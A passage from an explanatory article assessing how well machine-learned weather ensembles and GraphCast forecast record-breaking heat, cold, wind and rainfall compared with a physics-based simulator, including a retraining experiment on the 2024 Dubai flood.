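This is the opposite of what a soft cap would lead us to expect, but the result is less impressive than the scores suggest. Only 28 of the temperatures in the test were that far beyond the old record. The physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so false alarms worsened its score. On the 28 actual cases, it had a better twCRPS than three of the four learned ensembles. Some of its excess predictions may also come from the thresholds, which are ERA5's old records. The simulator's climate differs slightly from ERA5's,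 and if it runs warm in some places, it will cross the old records there too easily.

Cold records provide better evidence. There were 203 cases at two standard deviations, and all four learned ensembles predicted them more accurately than the simulator two days ahead. WeatherNext 2 averaged a twCRPS of 0.38 °C on these cases, about half the simulator's 0.74 °C. A learned ensemble can therefore predict some temperatures far outside the local range better than a leading simulator can.

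For wind, the learned ensembles' advantage over the simulator shrinks as the margin over the record and the lead time increase. Three of them were 16 to 19% better than the simulator two days ahead at the old record. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, two of the three were about 5% worse than the simulator, while the third, ArchesWeatherGen, kept its advantage. GenCast-mini was worse than the simulator throughout. WeatherNext 2 predicted these extreme winds about five times as often as they occurred, which a cap on its predictions could not cause.

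When scored against the HRES analysis, three of the four learned ensembles were generally worse than the simulator at the old heat record, though most of them were better than it further beyond the record. The exception at the record was WeatherNext 2, which had been fine-tuned on that analysis.

### New for one place or new for the model

Both studies of ensembles cover only 2022, and neighbouring cells often belong to the same heatwave or storm, so the studies contain far fewer independent events than record-breaking cells. WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021, but Wessel and colleagues took their old records from 1979 to 2017. Some of the "records" may have been lower than temperatures in the model's training data for the same place. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this by including data up to 2021 in their old records, but GenCast-mini's training data ended in 2018, so the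 comparison between the learned models is still uneven.

A global model's training data may also include similar weather from elsewhere. For example, the temperature that broke Britain's record in July 2022 would be ordinary in many hotter countries.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, studied the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. It brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over the area around the city, compared with a maximum of 33 mm for that area in GraphCast's training data. GraphCast still forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. Its training data included storms of the same type with at least as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere.

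To find out whether GraphCast had learned from those storms, the researchers trained it further on altered data. They limited the rain in similar storms outside Dubai to 30 mm and left the Dubai data unchanged. The new forecast for Dubai was only slightly above 30 mm, although the model still predicted the winds and pressure well. This shows that GraphCast applies what it learns in one region to another. The result is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate from milder storms, because GraphCast learned from the altered data that even the strongest storms bring only 30 mm.

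GraphCast underpredicted the heaviest storms of this type in the hemisphere. For five storms with more than 90 mm, its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, even though it had trained on storms with up to 126 mm. The researchers chose these five because they were the largest, so a forecast of the average would also have been too low for them. The withheld-cyclone experiment avoids this problem because it compared differently trained networks on the same storms.
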